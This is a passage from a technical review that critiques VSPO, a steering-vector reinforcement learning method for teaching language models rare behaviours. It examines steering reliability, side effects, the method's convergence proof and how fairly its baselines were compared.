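Zeng and colleagues' method gets no pairs from a problem on which every rollout fails. Such a problem can still benefit from directions learned on other problems, because the algorithm pools the pairs, but some problems must produce both successes and failures before steering can begin. There would be no pairs to subtract on the large star networks where every method Prakash and Buvanesh tried failed.

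The same problem arises with rare styles. A developer could build the vector from the model's own explanations, using "expert" instead of "correct" as the criterion, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 200 expert explanations would take about two million rollouts. VSPO avoids this by having Claude write the examples for both sides of the contrast.

However, text written by someone else may give a worse vector. *ROAST* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors built from supplied answers with vectors built from the model's own rollouts. On TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, vectors from supplied answers lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 48.8% to 35.2%, while vectors from the model's own rollouts left it at 49.2%. The two methods also scaled the vector differently, so a separate test on classifying film reviews better isolates the effect of the text's source.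 In that test, switching to the model's own rollouts raised accuracy from 78.5% to 82.7%, and better scaling raised it further to 85.2%.

In Zhang and colleagues' recipe, Claude rewrites correct answers from Qwen3-4B, so the reasoning is Qwen's but the expert wording, which the vector has to capture, is Claude's. They considered having Qwen write both versions but chose Claude because a base model may not produce clearly different versions on its own. When a model rarely shows a behaviour even on request, its developer may have no better option than using another model's wording.

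### Inputs that respond weakly or in reverse

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering raised the preference for the intended answer on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

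In VSPO, training on a prompt where steering works backwards would teach the model the opposite of what the developer wants, because the rollout at 0.3 still gets the highest behaviour reward. If steering moved two thirds of prompts the right way and one third the wrong way, by equal amounts, the average push would be a third of its full strength. The figures from Braun and colleagues may overstate the problem for long explanations, because they come from measuring changes in one older model's preference between two answer tokens. That model was Llama 2 7B. A shift in the wrong direction also may not change the answer.

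They found that steering worked better when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed the same way as the average, and when the two kinds of response formed separate clusters along the vector. A developer can check for both before training. Vectors computed from repeated samples of 5 to 30 pairs were very different, while those from 200 to 500 pairs were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). Zhang and colleagues' 200 pairs are at the bottom of that range. Stable vectors need not be unique, since different prompt formats for the same behaviour gave vectors with similarities as low as 0.07 that steered about equally well.

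In 2024 experiments, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors carried over to new prompts best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, according to the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Steering might still work for a rare behaviour, but evidence from common ones may overstate how well.

Mean-difference vectors also compare poorly with simply asking the model. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report results on AxBench, a benchmark that asks a model to work a given concept into its answers. A judge gives each answer three separate scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

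| Method | Gemma-2, 2B | Gemma-2, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.18–0.30 | 0.16–0.32 |
| Vector trained with the new method | 0.61–0.76 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Prompt | 0.70–0.73 | 1.07–1.08 |

The new method trains the vector to make responses with the concept more probable than responses without it. This takes more work than subtracting two averages, but the trained vector would fit into VSPO without other changes. On Gemma-3 27B, a newer and larger model, the trained vector scored 1.27 and prompting scored 1.55. Most AxBench concepts are topics, such as terms related to apple trees, so the ranking might differ for an explanation style. A developer whose model responds well to prompting still has good reason to try that first.

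Steering works better than prompting when other text in the prompt conflicts with the request. Wu and colleagues gave models a rule against certain kinds of output, then had the user try to override it. Gemma-3 27B scored 0.28 for keeping to the rule with a system prompt placed before the user's message, and 0.73 with a trained steering vector. A misleading hint also conflicts with the developer's instructions, so steering may be a better way to get the model to resist the hint than a prompt asking it to think independently.

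### Side effects

VSPO reinforces whatever the vector changes, so it matters how many other traits the vector changes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and had an independent judge score every response on all 67.

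Steering one behaviour also changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. In the two larger models, the largest tenth of these side effects exceeded 0.75 points.

One pattern, in which steering tended to make responses either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and guidance, accounted for about 64% of the variation. About half of the significant side effects remained after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. Expert style, as Zhang and colleagues define it, leaves out routine steps, so an expert vector may also make responses terser in general. Shorter derivations would be welcome, but fewer offers of help or less explanation of difficult steps might not be.

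Side effects are also hard to predict by comparing vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects, and the best similarity measure tested explained at most 23% of the variation. Low similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged. A model of how a change at one layer spreads to later ones worked better. Without any steering, it correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged.

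The safety benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) indicates that steering's harmful side effects tend to be larger than its beneficial ones. Of 990 measurements outside the steered behaviour, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. When the researchers squared the changes, which gives large ones more weight, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total.

These studies steered finished models, and training may spread or weaken a side effect. A developer using VSPO should still measure more than expertise and accuracy, because the main reward protects only accuracy. The developer could also sample with steering but have a judge reward the text itself. That brings back the judge's cost, noise and exploitable mistakes, but the bonus would favour steered rollouts that actually show the style.

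### Choosing the layer and the strength

Some behaviours do not respond to steering at any reasonable setting. Ong and colleagues could steer 52 of the 67 behaviours in each of the two Gemma models and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They found the layers at which steering worked and chose one near the middle of that range, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. Steering too strongly made the text degenerate, and the usable range of strengths varied a lot between models.

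Researchers have not settled on which layers to steer. Zhang and colleagues search for a separate layer for each behaviour, while Zeng and colleagues use the same block in all three of their models. In *ROAST*, Su and colleagues steer all layers, but only for the first token the model generates. Steering strengths are also not comparable across methods, because the vectors are scaled differently. The coefficient of 0.3 in VSPO applies to a vector scaled by its effect on the behaviour score, whereas the strength of 0.5 in Activation-Space Exploration multiplies a vector of length 1. Copying a strength from one method to another could have no effect or make the model produce gibberish.

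Too large a coefficient is especially harmful in VSPO. If the text at 0.3 is incoherent and the answer is wrong, the main reward usually discourages it. But on a hard problem where all five answers are wrong, the incoherent text receives the group's highest advantage, +1.41. Small coefficients reduce this risk but produce fewer examples of a behaviour that needs strong steering.

### Whether steering can add an ability

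The most favourable evidence for steering comes from vectors trained with reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained only one steering vector per layer, rewarding correct answers. They compared the result with ordinary training of all the weights on the same data.

| Model and test | Before | Steering vectors only | All weights |
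|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models already had the skills and that training only amplified them. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the vectors in late layers favoured words such as "because" and "therefore", which is consistent with amplifying reasoning the model could already do. However, the conclusion depends on their working assumption that a vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones, and the experiment did not test that assumption. The near-zero starting scores may also exaggerate how much skill the models lacked, because the reward required the answer in a marked box and some early failures were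 probably due to formatting.

All of these models had success rates above zero before training, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on, and the vectors came from training on thousands of problems. A vector made by subtracting two averages is much weaker. Zeng and colleagues derived their directions from correct and incorrect answers, yet adding them to an untrained model raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A similar vector is therefore unlikely to teach a model to search a star network if the model has never found a correct path.

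Resisting a misleading hint is a better candidate, since the model can often solve the same problem without the hint. Expert style is probably another, because technical training data contains a lot of formal notation and compact derivation. The developer can check this before training by generating 100 responses at each of the five coefficients and having a judge score them for expertise. That takes 500 scores, about as many as a bonus reward requires for one training step. If expertise does not rise with the coefficient, VSPO would reward differences in expertise that are not present in the text.

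## What the proof in favour of steering shows

Zhang and colleagues support VSPO with a proof that it can need fewer training steps than GRPO with a bonus reward. The proof has almost no bearing on rare behaviours, because one of its conditions can hold only if the unsteered model already shows the behaviour half the time.

### The simplified problem

The proof uses the same fixed list of responses as the condition on the bonus weight, a set-up known as a *bandit*. Each of the $K$ responses earns a total reward $r(i)=x(i)+\alpha y(i)$, which is its task score plus its weighted behaviour score. The weight $\alpha$ is large enough for the target response $i^*$ to earn the most. The gap $\Delta_i=r(i^*)-r(i)$ is how far response $i$ falls short of the target's reward, and $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps.

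Under VSPO, half of each group comes from a policy $\pi^+$ steered towards the behaviour and half from a policy $\pi^-$ steered away from it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the unsteered policy is exactly their average:

$$\pi(i)=\frac{\pi^+(i)+\pi^-(i)}{2}$$

The reward for a rollout from $\pi^+$ is its task score plus $\alpha$ times the average behaviour score under $\pi^+$. The reward for a rollout from $\pi^-$ is defined the same way, with the average taken under $\pi^-$. These averages replace the steering coefficients that the real algorithm uses in its reward.

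Both methods update the policy by the same rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i)\;\propto\;\pi(i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\,A(i)}{G\,\pi(i)}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the group size, $\eta$ is the step size, and $A(i)$ is the total advantage assigned to response $i$ in a group. The proof replaces the advantages of an actual group with values calculated from averages over all possible groups.

### The two propositions

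Proposition 1 states that GRPO with a bonus brings the average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after

$$T^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{2\eta\,(1-\frac1G)\,\Delta_{\min}}\,\log\frac{C_0}{\varepsilon},\qquad C_0=\sum_{i\neq i^*}\frac{\pi_0(i)}{\pi_0(i^*)}\,\Delta_i$$

steps, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training.

The proof tracks the ratio of each wrong response's probability to the target's, $q_i=\pi(i)/\pi(i^*)$. GRPO's averaged advantage for response $i$ is $(G-1)\,\pi(i)\,(r(i)-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The update rule divides this by $G\pi(i)$, which cancels $\pi(i)$, so each step multiplies $q_i$ by $\exp(-\eta(1-\frac1G)\Delta_i/\sigma)$. Since $\sigma$ is at most $\Delta_{\max}/2$, every ratio shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The remaining error is at most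 the sum of $q_i\Delta_i$, which starts at $C_0$, and the formula gives the number of steps needed to bring that sum down to $\varepsilon$.

Proposition 2 gives the matching figure for VSPO:

$$T^{\text{VSPO}}=\frac{\lambda\,\Delta_{\max}}{2\eta\sqrt{1-\frac1G}\,\left((1-\frac1G)\Delta_{\min}+\gamma\right)}\,\log\frac{C_0}{\varepsilon}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how much steering helps, and it acts like an addition to the smallest gap. The number $\lambda$ is the full range of task scores plus $\alpha$ times the full range of behaviour scores, divided by $\Delta_{\max}$. It is at least 1 and makes the bound longer. Corollary 3 concludes that $T^{\text{VSPO}}<T^{\text{GRPO}}$ whenever

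$$\gamma>\min\left\{\lambda,\tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right\}\Delta_{\min}$$

For example, with groups of eight, gaps from 0.1 to 1, $\lambda$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 0.2, VSPO's figure is 35% lower.

Both figures are upper limits on the training time. A smaller limit for VSPO means that the proof guarantees its success by an earlier point in training, but GRPO might still finish first in practice. The corollary also does not apply in many cases, because Zhang and colleagues show that $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\lambda\Delta_{\max}/G$. With groups of eight and $\lambda = 2$, the corollary's condition can hold only if the largest gap is more than four times the smallest.

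### Why the base rate hardly matters in the proof

Both formulas depend on the target's base rate $p$ only through $C_0$. If every other response has a gap of 1, then $C_0=(1-p)/p$, and the number of steps grows with $\log(1/p)$. The table uses Proposition 1 with a final error of 0.01, groups of eight and $\eta=0.1$. The last column gives the chance that ordinary sampling at the base rate would produce the target at least once in that many steps.

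| Base rate | Steps | Chance of sampling the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 79 | 6% |
| 0.0001% | 106 | 0.08% |

According to the proposition, lowering the base rate from 10% to one in a million lengthens training by a factor of only 2.7. In a real run with these rewards, however, nothing would change until the target behaviour appeared, and more than 99.9% of runs would reach step 106 without producing it.

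The averages hide this because they give the target a little credit in every group. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a real group of eight almost always gives the target an advantage of zero. When the target does appear, the update rule divides its advantage of about 2.5 by $G\pi(i^*)$, or 0.0008, making the exponent about $3{,}100\,\eta$. Averaging also hides the effect that Plyusov and colleagues describe, in which rare correct responses lose probability when a group does not contain them.

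The proof's values are also only approximate averages. Zhang and colleagues average the numerator of the advantage and the variance separately, then divide the first average by the square root of the second. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact average for yes-or-no rewards and shows that the usual $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is only its limit for large groups. For a group of eight and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the proof gives the target an advantage of 0.07 per group, while the true average is about 0.002.

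Sampling can also change where training ends up. Apart from the division by $\sigma$, the proof's GRPO update is the natural policy gradient, a standard method that adds a multiple of each response's reward to its score. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai et al., 2021) proves that this method approaches the best response exponentially fast with exact gradients. With sampled responses, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on any response, including the worst. A sampled response gains probability and so is sampled more often, until the others almost never appear. The paper assumes positive rewards and does not subtract a group average, so its failure result does not transfer directly to GRPO. But it shows that convergence proved for averaged updates can fail for sampled ones.

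Exact averages alone do not produce the mild logarithmic dependence in Proposition 1 either. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the ordinary policy gradient with unlimited samples. When training starts from a weak policy that gives the best of $K$ responses a small probability $p$, it stays near inferior responses for at least on the order of $(1/p)^{K-1}$ steps. If the algorithm instead keeps training on samples from an older policy for about $1/p$ steps at a time, it needs only about $(1/p)\log(1/p)$ steps. With three responses and $p$ at 1%, these expressions are 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constants. The logarithm in Proposition 1 arises because $\pi(i)$ cancels in the update rule, and a language model's gradient update does not divide by $\pi(i)$.

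### Steering can at most double a probability

The averaging assumption limits steering far more than the real algorithm does. Since $\pi^-(i)$ cannot be negative, $\pi^+(i)$ is at most $2\pi(i)$. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can therefore rise to at most 1 in 5,000. A group of $G$ rollouts contains the target on average

$$\frac G2\,\pi^+(i^*)+\frac G2\,\pi^-(i^*)=G\,\pi(i^*)$$

times, exactly as often as without steering. The main practical reason to steer, which is to get more examples of the behaviour, is absent from the proof.

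When the behaviour is rare, the formulas can give the bonus a larger first update than steering. Suppose all answers are correct, only the target shows the behaviour, and its base rate is 1 in 10,000. With groups of eight, the proof's GRPO update raises the target's log-odds by $87.5\,\eta$ at the first step, while the best steering that the averaging assumption allows raises them by $0.94\,\eta$. The exact average for GRPO is about $2.5\,\eta$, which is still higher than the figure for steering. This is the reverse of what the argument for steering claims, and it happens because the formulas ignore the groups that miss the target and don't let steering make the target common.

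Measurements of steering look different. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist. Over a moderate range of strengths, steering shifted the log-odds of answering in character in proportion to the steering coefficient. A formula combining this effect with the number of examples in the prompt predicted held-out averages with a correlation of 0.98.

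Steering that shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by 5 multiplies its odds by 148. A base rate of 0.01% becomes 1.5% under positive steering and nearly zero under negative steering. The average of the two is 0.73%, or 73 times the unsteered rate, so the averaging assumption fails badly. It is roughly right only for weak steering, which produces few extra examples.

### The condition that excludes rare behaviours

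Proposition 2 also requires the steering to be *$\gamma$-good*. The definition uses the *relative contrast* of each response,

$$\rho(i)=\frac{\pi^+(i)-\pi^-(i)}{\pi^+(i)+\pi^-(i)}$$

and the difference $\delta_y$ between the average behaviour scores under $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. With $\delta$ as the same difference for the total reward, the condition is that at every training step and for every response $i\neq i^*$,

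$$\frac{\delta}{2G}\big(\rho(i^*)-\rho(i)\big)\ge\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_y\big(\rho(i^*)-\rho(i)\big)\ge 2\big(y(i^*)-y(i)\big)$$

The second inequality is much stronger than it looks. Zhang and colleagues prove the first step below, and the others follow from their definitions.

1. The relative contrast lies between −1 and 1, so $\rho(i^*)-\rho(i)$ is at most 2.
2. Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest behaviour scores, and suppose it is above zero. Two averages of these scores cannot differ by more than $D$, so $\delta_y$ is at most $D$.
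3. Take $i$ to be a response with the lowest behaviour score. The right side of the inequality is then $2D$.
4. The left side is at most $2\times D$, so the inequality can hold only with equality, which requires $\delta_y=D$.
5. The averages differ by $D$ only if every response from $\pi^+$ has the highest score and every response from $\pi^-$ has the lowest.
6. The unsteered policy is the average of the two, so it puts exactly half its probability on responses with the highest behaviour score and half on those with the lowest.

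If both factors on the left are negative, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ swap roles and step 6 is the same. The proof therefore requires a base rate of 50%. If the target behaviour scores 1 and everything else scores 0, then at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, $\delta_y$ is at most 0.0002, so the left side is at most 0.0004, while the right side is 2.

The condition also conflicts with the convergence it is meant to guarantee. Corollary 3 needs a positive $\gamma$, so the first inequality requires the target to have a higher relative contrast than every other response. But step 5 gives all responses with the highest behaviour score the same contrast, so the target must be the only response with that score, and its probability must be exactly one half. The proof then shows that an update shrinks the ratio of every other response to the target. This raises the target's probability above one half, so the condition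 fails at the next step. Proposition 2 requires the condition to hold at every step, so the proposition and its corollary apply to no training run in which behaviour scores differ.

A weaker inequality would not repair the proof. As training approaches the target, the unsteered probability of all other responses goes to zero. Steering can at most double that probability, so $\delta_y$ also goes to zero, and the behaviour reward stops separating the two halves of the group. If another response has a higher task score than the target, the task reward then moves the policy back towards that response. A repaired proof would have to cover only targets that don't reduce accuracy, stop before convergence, or drop the averaging assumption. These problems don't count against the algorithm itself, because real steered samples need not satisfy the averaging assumption.

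### What a proof for rare behaviours would have to model

A suitable proof would start with finite groups and give the steered model its own success rate. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* does this for hints in the prompt. If an unguided rollout succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$, a group of $K$ unguided and $K_g$ guided rollouts contains at least one success with probability

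$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

With four guided and four unguided rollouts, $p$ at 0.01% and $s$ at 20%, this probability is 59%, compared with 0.08% for eight unguided rollouts. For a bandit with two responses, the paper proves that expected training time grows only with $\log(1/p)$ with guidance, while ordinary GRPO needs time at least proportional to $1/p$. The case for VSPO depends on an advantage of this kind.

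The theorem assumes that strong enough hints keep $s$ above a fixed level however small $p$ is. That is plausible for a hint that reveals most of the solution, but a steering vector adds to the model's existing log-odds. Adding 7.8 to the log-odds raises a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to 20%, but raises one in a million to only 0.25%. Reaching 20% from one in a million would take a vector about 1.6 times as strong.

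Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a way to account for the harm done by that extra strength. They analyse a simplified language model in which steering with coefficient $c$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{c\,M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in texts that show the behaviour, minus its average in texts that do not. The probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as $c$ increases, so it can grow by far more than a factor of two. For small $c$, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rises with $c^2$. Tests on eleven language models mostly showed the S-shaped curve and consistently showed the rise in error near $c = 0$, though the error levelled off under strong steering. If the error still rose with $c^2$ at the strengths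 a rare behaviour needs, steering 1.6 times as hard would add about 2.5 times as much error.

A proof for VSPO would also have to account for how VSPO updates the model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* trains the unguided model to imitate guided successes, which directly raises the log-odds of a rare response. VSPO's behaviour reward depends only on the coefficient, so the proof would need a lower bound on how much more often the behaviour appears at high coefficients than at low ones. That bound would have to hold as the model changes while the steering vector stays fixed.

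## What the direct comparison found

Zhang and colleagues also tested VSPO against a bonus reward and five other methods. VSPO had the best style score and the highest accuracy in all four comparisons of explanation style, often by a wide margin. It is harder to tell why VSPO did better, partly because the bonus baseline's results on MATH barely improved on any measure, including accuracy.

### Models, behaviours and baselines

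Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, and the reinforcement learning runs lasted 100 steps. The four target behaviours were explanation style (expert or elementary), tone (confident or cautious), resistance to misleading hints, and short answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored style and tone from 0 to 100.

The bonus baseline was ordinary GRPO with a language model's style score added to the correctness reward. For short answers, Zhang and colleagues used a length penalty instead. For the demonstration baseline, they fine-tuned the model for two epochs on a teacher's responses in the target style, with the same number of examples as they used to build the steering vector. They also trained that fine-tuned model with GRPO for 100 steps as a separate baseline. For another, they added a request for the target style to the prompt during sampling and removed it before the update.

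The last two baselines adapt existing methods in which a model learns from itself. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the model learns to respond as it does when its prompt contains demonstrations. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), it learns from its own best rollouts, which Zhang and colleagues chose for both correctness and style.

### Expert and elementary explanations

The table gives the average style score for each method, with accuracy in brackets. Higher scores mean a more expert style, so lower scores are better in the elementary columns.

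| Training | Expert, MMLU-Pro | Expert, MATH | Elementary, MMLU-Pro | Elementary, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 (44.0%) | 26.5 (75.1%) | 26.3 (44.0%) | 26.5 (75.1%) |
| Bonus reward | 30.6 (63.5%) | 27.0 (75.2%) | 25.8 (60.1%) | 24.3 (73.7%) |
| Demonstrations | 45.0 (66.3%) | 43.1 (74.0%) | 21.4 (64.9%) | 22.4 (73.9%) |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 29.1 (71.6%) | 38.1 (75.2%) | 28.0 (67.5%) | 24.8 (77.0%) |
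| SDFT | 33.4 (61.3%) | 40.6 (76.3%) | 20.7 (59.3%) | 23.1 (76.9%) |
| SDPO | 31.2 (45.2%) | 29.2 (72.9%) | 22.5 (54.8%) | 25.4 (73.8%) |
| Prompted rollouts | 30.5 (59.2%) | 39.8 (75.3%) | 26.1 (52.9%) | 20.1 (76.4%) |
| VSPO | 64.3 (75.4%) | 46.1 (83.6%) | 12.4 (73.7%) | 19.9 (84.5%) |

On MMLU-Pro, VSPO raised the expertise score by 38 points, while the bonus raised it by 4.3. VSPO's lead in style was much smaller on MATH, at 3 points over demonstrations for expert style and 0.2 points over prompted rollouts for elementary style. But its accuracy on MATH was more than 7 percentage points higher than that of every other method.

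The original accuracy of 44.0% on MMLU-Pro probably understates the model's ability. Fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations raised it to 66.3%, and so few examples can hardly add that much knowledge. Many of the errors before fine-tuning may have come from the answer format or from responses that ran too long.

On MMLU-Pro, GRPO undid most of what the demonstrations had taught. The expert score fell from 45.0 to 29.1, and the model trained on elementary demonstrations ended up less elementary than the original. This is unsurprising, because Zhang and colleagues say this GRPO stage optimised only the task reward, not the style. They did not try demonstrations followed by GRPO with a bonus. That would have been a much stronger competitor, because the demonstrations would have made the style common and the bonus could then have maintained it.

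The prompted baseline also had disadvantages that a developer could avoid. Asking Qwen3-4B for an expert explanation sometimes produced a more elementary one than usual. VSPO varies the steering strength within each group of rollouts, but the prompted baseline used the same request for every rollout in a group, so training gave no net reinforcement to a style they all shared. A closer match to VSPO would request an expert explanation in some rollouts and an elementary one in others, then reward each rollout according to its request.

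The elementary prompt printed in the paper's appendix is contradictory as well. It opens with a request for a solution "at an expert review level", followed by a description of an elementary style and an instruction to follow the expert-level guidance exactly. If Zhang and colleagues used this text for the baseline, it could explain why the elementary score on MMLU-Pro barely changed, although the same method worked well on MATH.

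### Tone, misleading hints and short answers

Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for confident and cautious tone on MMLU-Pro, with VSPO giving the best combination of tone and accuracy.

With misleading hints, accuracy began at 23.6%. VSPO raised it to 64.2%, the highest of any method, and the model agreed with the hint less often. The bonus baseline in this test was plain GRPO. If every question had the initial success rate of 23.6%, 88% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. Many groups contained none, so those groups must have come mostly from much harder questions.

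VSPO's average reward was higher from the start of training, which can happen even though its steering coefficients average zero. For example, if positive steering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7 and negative steering divides them by 7, a success rate of 23.6% becomes 68.4% with positive steering and 4.2% with negative steering, for an average of 36.3%.

Some of the final gain probably has little to do with hints. The questions appear to come from MMLU-Pro, where the original model scored 44.0% without a hint and ordinary training with a bonus raised that score to about 60%. A model that got better at these questions in general would also do better on them with a hint. All the hints were wrong, so a model that learned to reject every hint would also score well. Testing the same questions with no hint, a wrong hint and a correct hint would separate these possibilities.

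For short answers, Zhang and colleagues mainly trained two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using steering vectors from an earlier paper. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, VSPO's responses averaged 2,345 tokens, about 10% fewer than the 2,617 with the length penalty, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 60.8% compared with 59.1%. The small gap fits the sampling argument, since length varies even in ordinary rollouts.

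### Evidence for the sampling explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute VSPO's success to better samples. Their most direct evidence is that the original model's responses had a narrow range of style scores. Steered responses covered a wider range and reached higher scores, while the scores of prompted and rewritten responses tended to cluster or shift unpredictably.

However, the elementary results suggest that rarity was not the bonus's only problem. The original model averaged about 26, already below the limit of 30 that Zhang and colleagues set for elementary examples. The bonus still lowered the score by only 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro. A lack of variation between responses would explain the small change, as would too little weight on the bonus.

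Zhang and colleagues also measured how probable each kind of text is under the original model. Steered text was more probable (it had a lower average negative log-likelihood per token) than prompted or rewritten text, even at the largest coefficient used in training. They conclude that steered text stays close to what the model would naturally write, which should make it easier to learn from.

An average over tokens can hide the few choices that make a response rare. In the earlier example, expert style depended on two tokens that each had a 1% probability. Together they add 9.2 to the response's total negative log-likelihood, which raises the average over 500 tokens by only 0.018. Repetitive text can also produce a low average. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which used steered responses to train safety detectors, found that stronger steering consistently made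 responses less varied. Only about 30% of its runs led to high performance. VSPO mixes several steering strengths, which may offset the loss of variety, but Zhang and colleagues measured variety only in the style score.

They also applied the original steering vector to later versions of the model, and the expertise scores kept rising. They describe this as an automatic curriculum, in which steering produces increasingly expert examples as training proceeds. But the model itself was becoming more expert, so the steered scores could have risen even if the vector had lost some of its effect. Unsteered scores from the same versions would show whether it had.

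Other evidence suggests that such vectors do last. In *ERRV*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for short, correct reasoning taken before and after reinforcement learning, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.83 in both model pairs they tested.

VSPO changes both the samples and the reward, and none of these measurements separates the two effects. A run that used steered rollouts but had a judge score the text would help separate them. If it matched VSPO, the better samples would account for the gain. If it did much worse, VSPO's advantage would depend on rewarding the coefficient, which has a wide spread and no scoring noise.

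Training towards expert style and towards elementary style raised accuracy by similar amounts, so neither style can be the cause of the gains. Variation among the rollouts may be enough to produce them. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, random steering directions produced nearly half of the accuracy gain, but Zhang and colleagues report no test with a random direction.

### Whether the bonus had a fair chance

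Zhang and colleagues do not report the bonus's weight or describe any attempt to tune it. With a narrow range of style scores, a bonus weighted equally with correctness would have had almost no influence on the updates. The experiment therefore does not show whether the bonus failed for lack of examples or because it was too small.

The baseline's accuracy suggests a problem beyond the rarity of the styles. On MATH, training with the expert bonus raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and training with the elementary bonus lowered it by 1.4. There was room to improve, since VSPO reached 83.6%. Correct answers were also common from the start. At a success rate of 75%, about 90% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers if all problems were equally hard. A rare style cannot explain a failure to learn correctness, so the cause may have been a poor learning rate, a noisy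 judge or too few steps.

The paper also doesn't give a group size for each method, so it is unclear whether the methods generated equal numbers of rollouts. It lists five coefficients as an example and assumes eight rollouts per prompt in its cost estimate.

*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) took more care with its baselines. It gave plain GRPO the same total generation budget as its own method, an average of 22 rollouts per prompt. It tuned each of the other baselines in three runs and reported the configuration that did best on validation data, because results from guided reinforcement learning can vary substantially between runs.

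Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. When Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on MATH with three random seeds in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the noise to expect. Reinforcement learning may be more or less variable than that, but VSPO's lead of 7 to 8 points on MATH is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.7-point difference for short answers could be due to chance.

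A stronger baseline algorithm might also have narrowed the gap. When Zeng and colleagues added steering to Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove a response-length bias, accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose by only 1.34 points, compared with 4.87 when they added it to standard GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also did not test normalizing the bonus and correctness rewards separately, which would have kept the correctness reward from outweighing the bonus.

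Larger groups would probably have helped the bonus less than steering or demonstrations would. Suppose ordinary style scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The most expert response would then average about 4 points above the mean in a group of eight and about 7 points above it in a group of 64, which is still only about 34 out of 100 on MATH. Steering or demonstrations can reach scores that repeated sampling would almost never produce.

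### What the style scores measure

The results are average scores, so they do not show how often expert explanations occurred before or after training. VSPO averaged 64.3 on MMLU-Pro and 46.1 on MATH, both below the minimum of 70 for expert examples. The share of responses scoring at least 70 before and after training would have shown whether a rare behaviour had become common.

One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the expert style, which is supposed to leave out routine steps. In this example, the expert response to a psychology question begins by explaining four basic terms, then goes through all ten answer options one at a time. A single example proves little, but it is a reason to want ratings from human experts, which the paper does not report.

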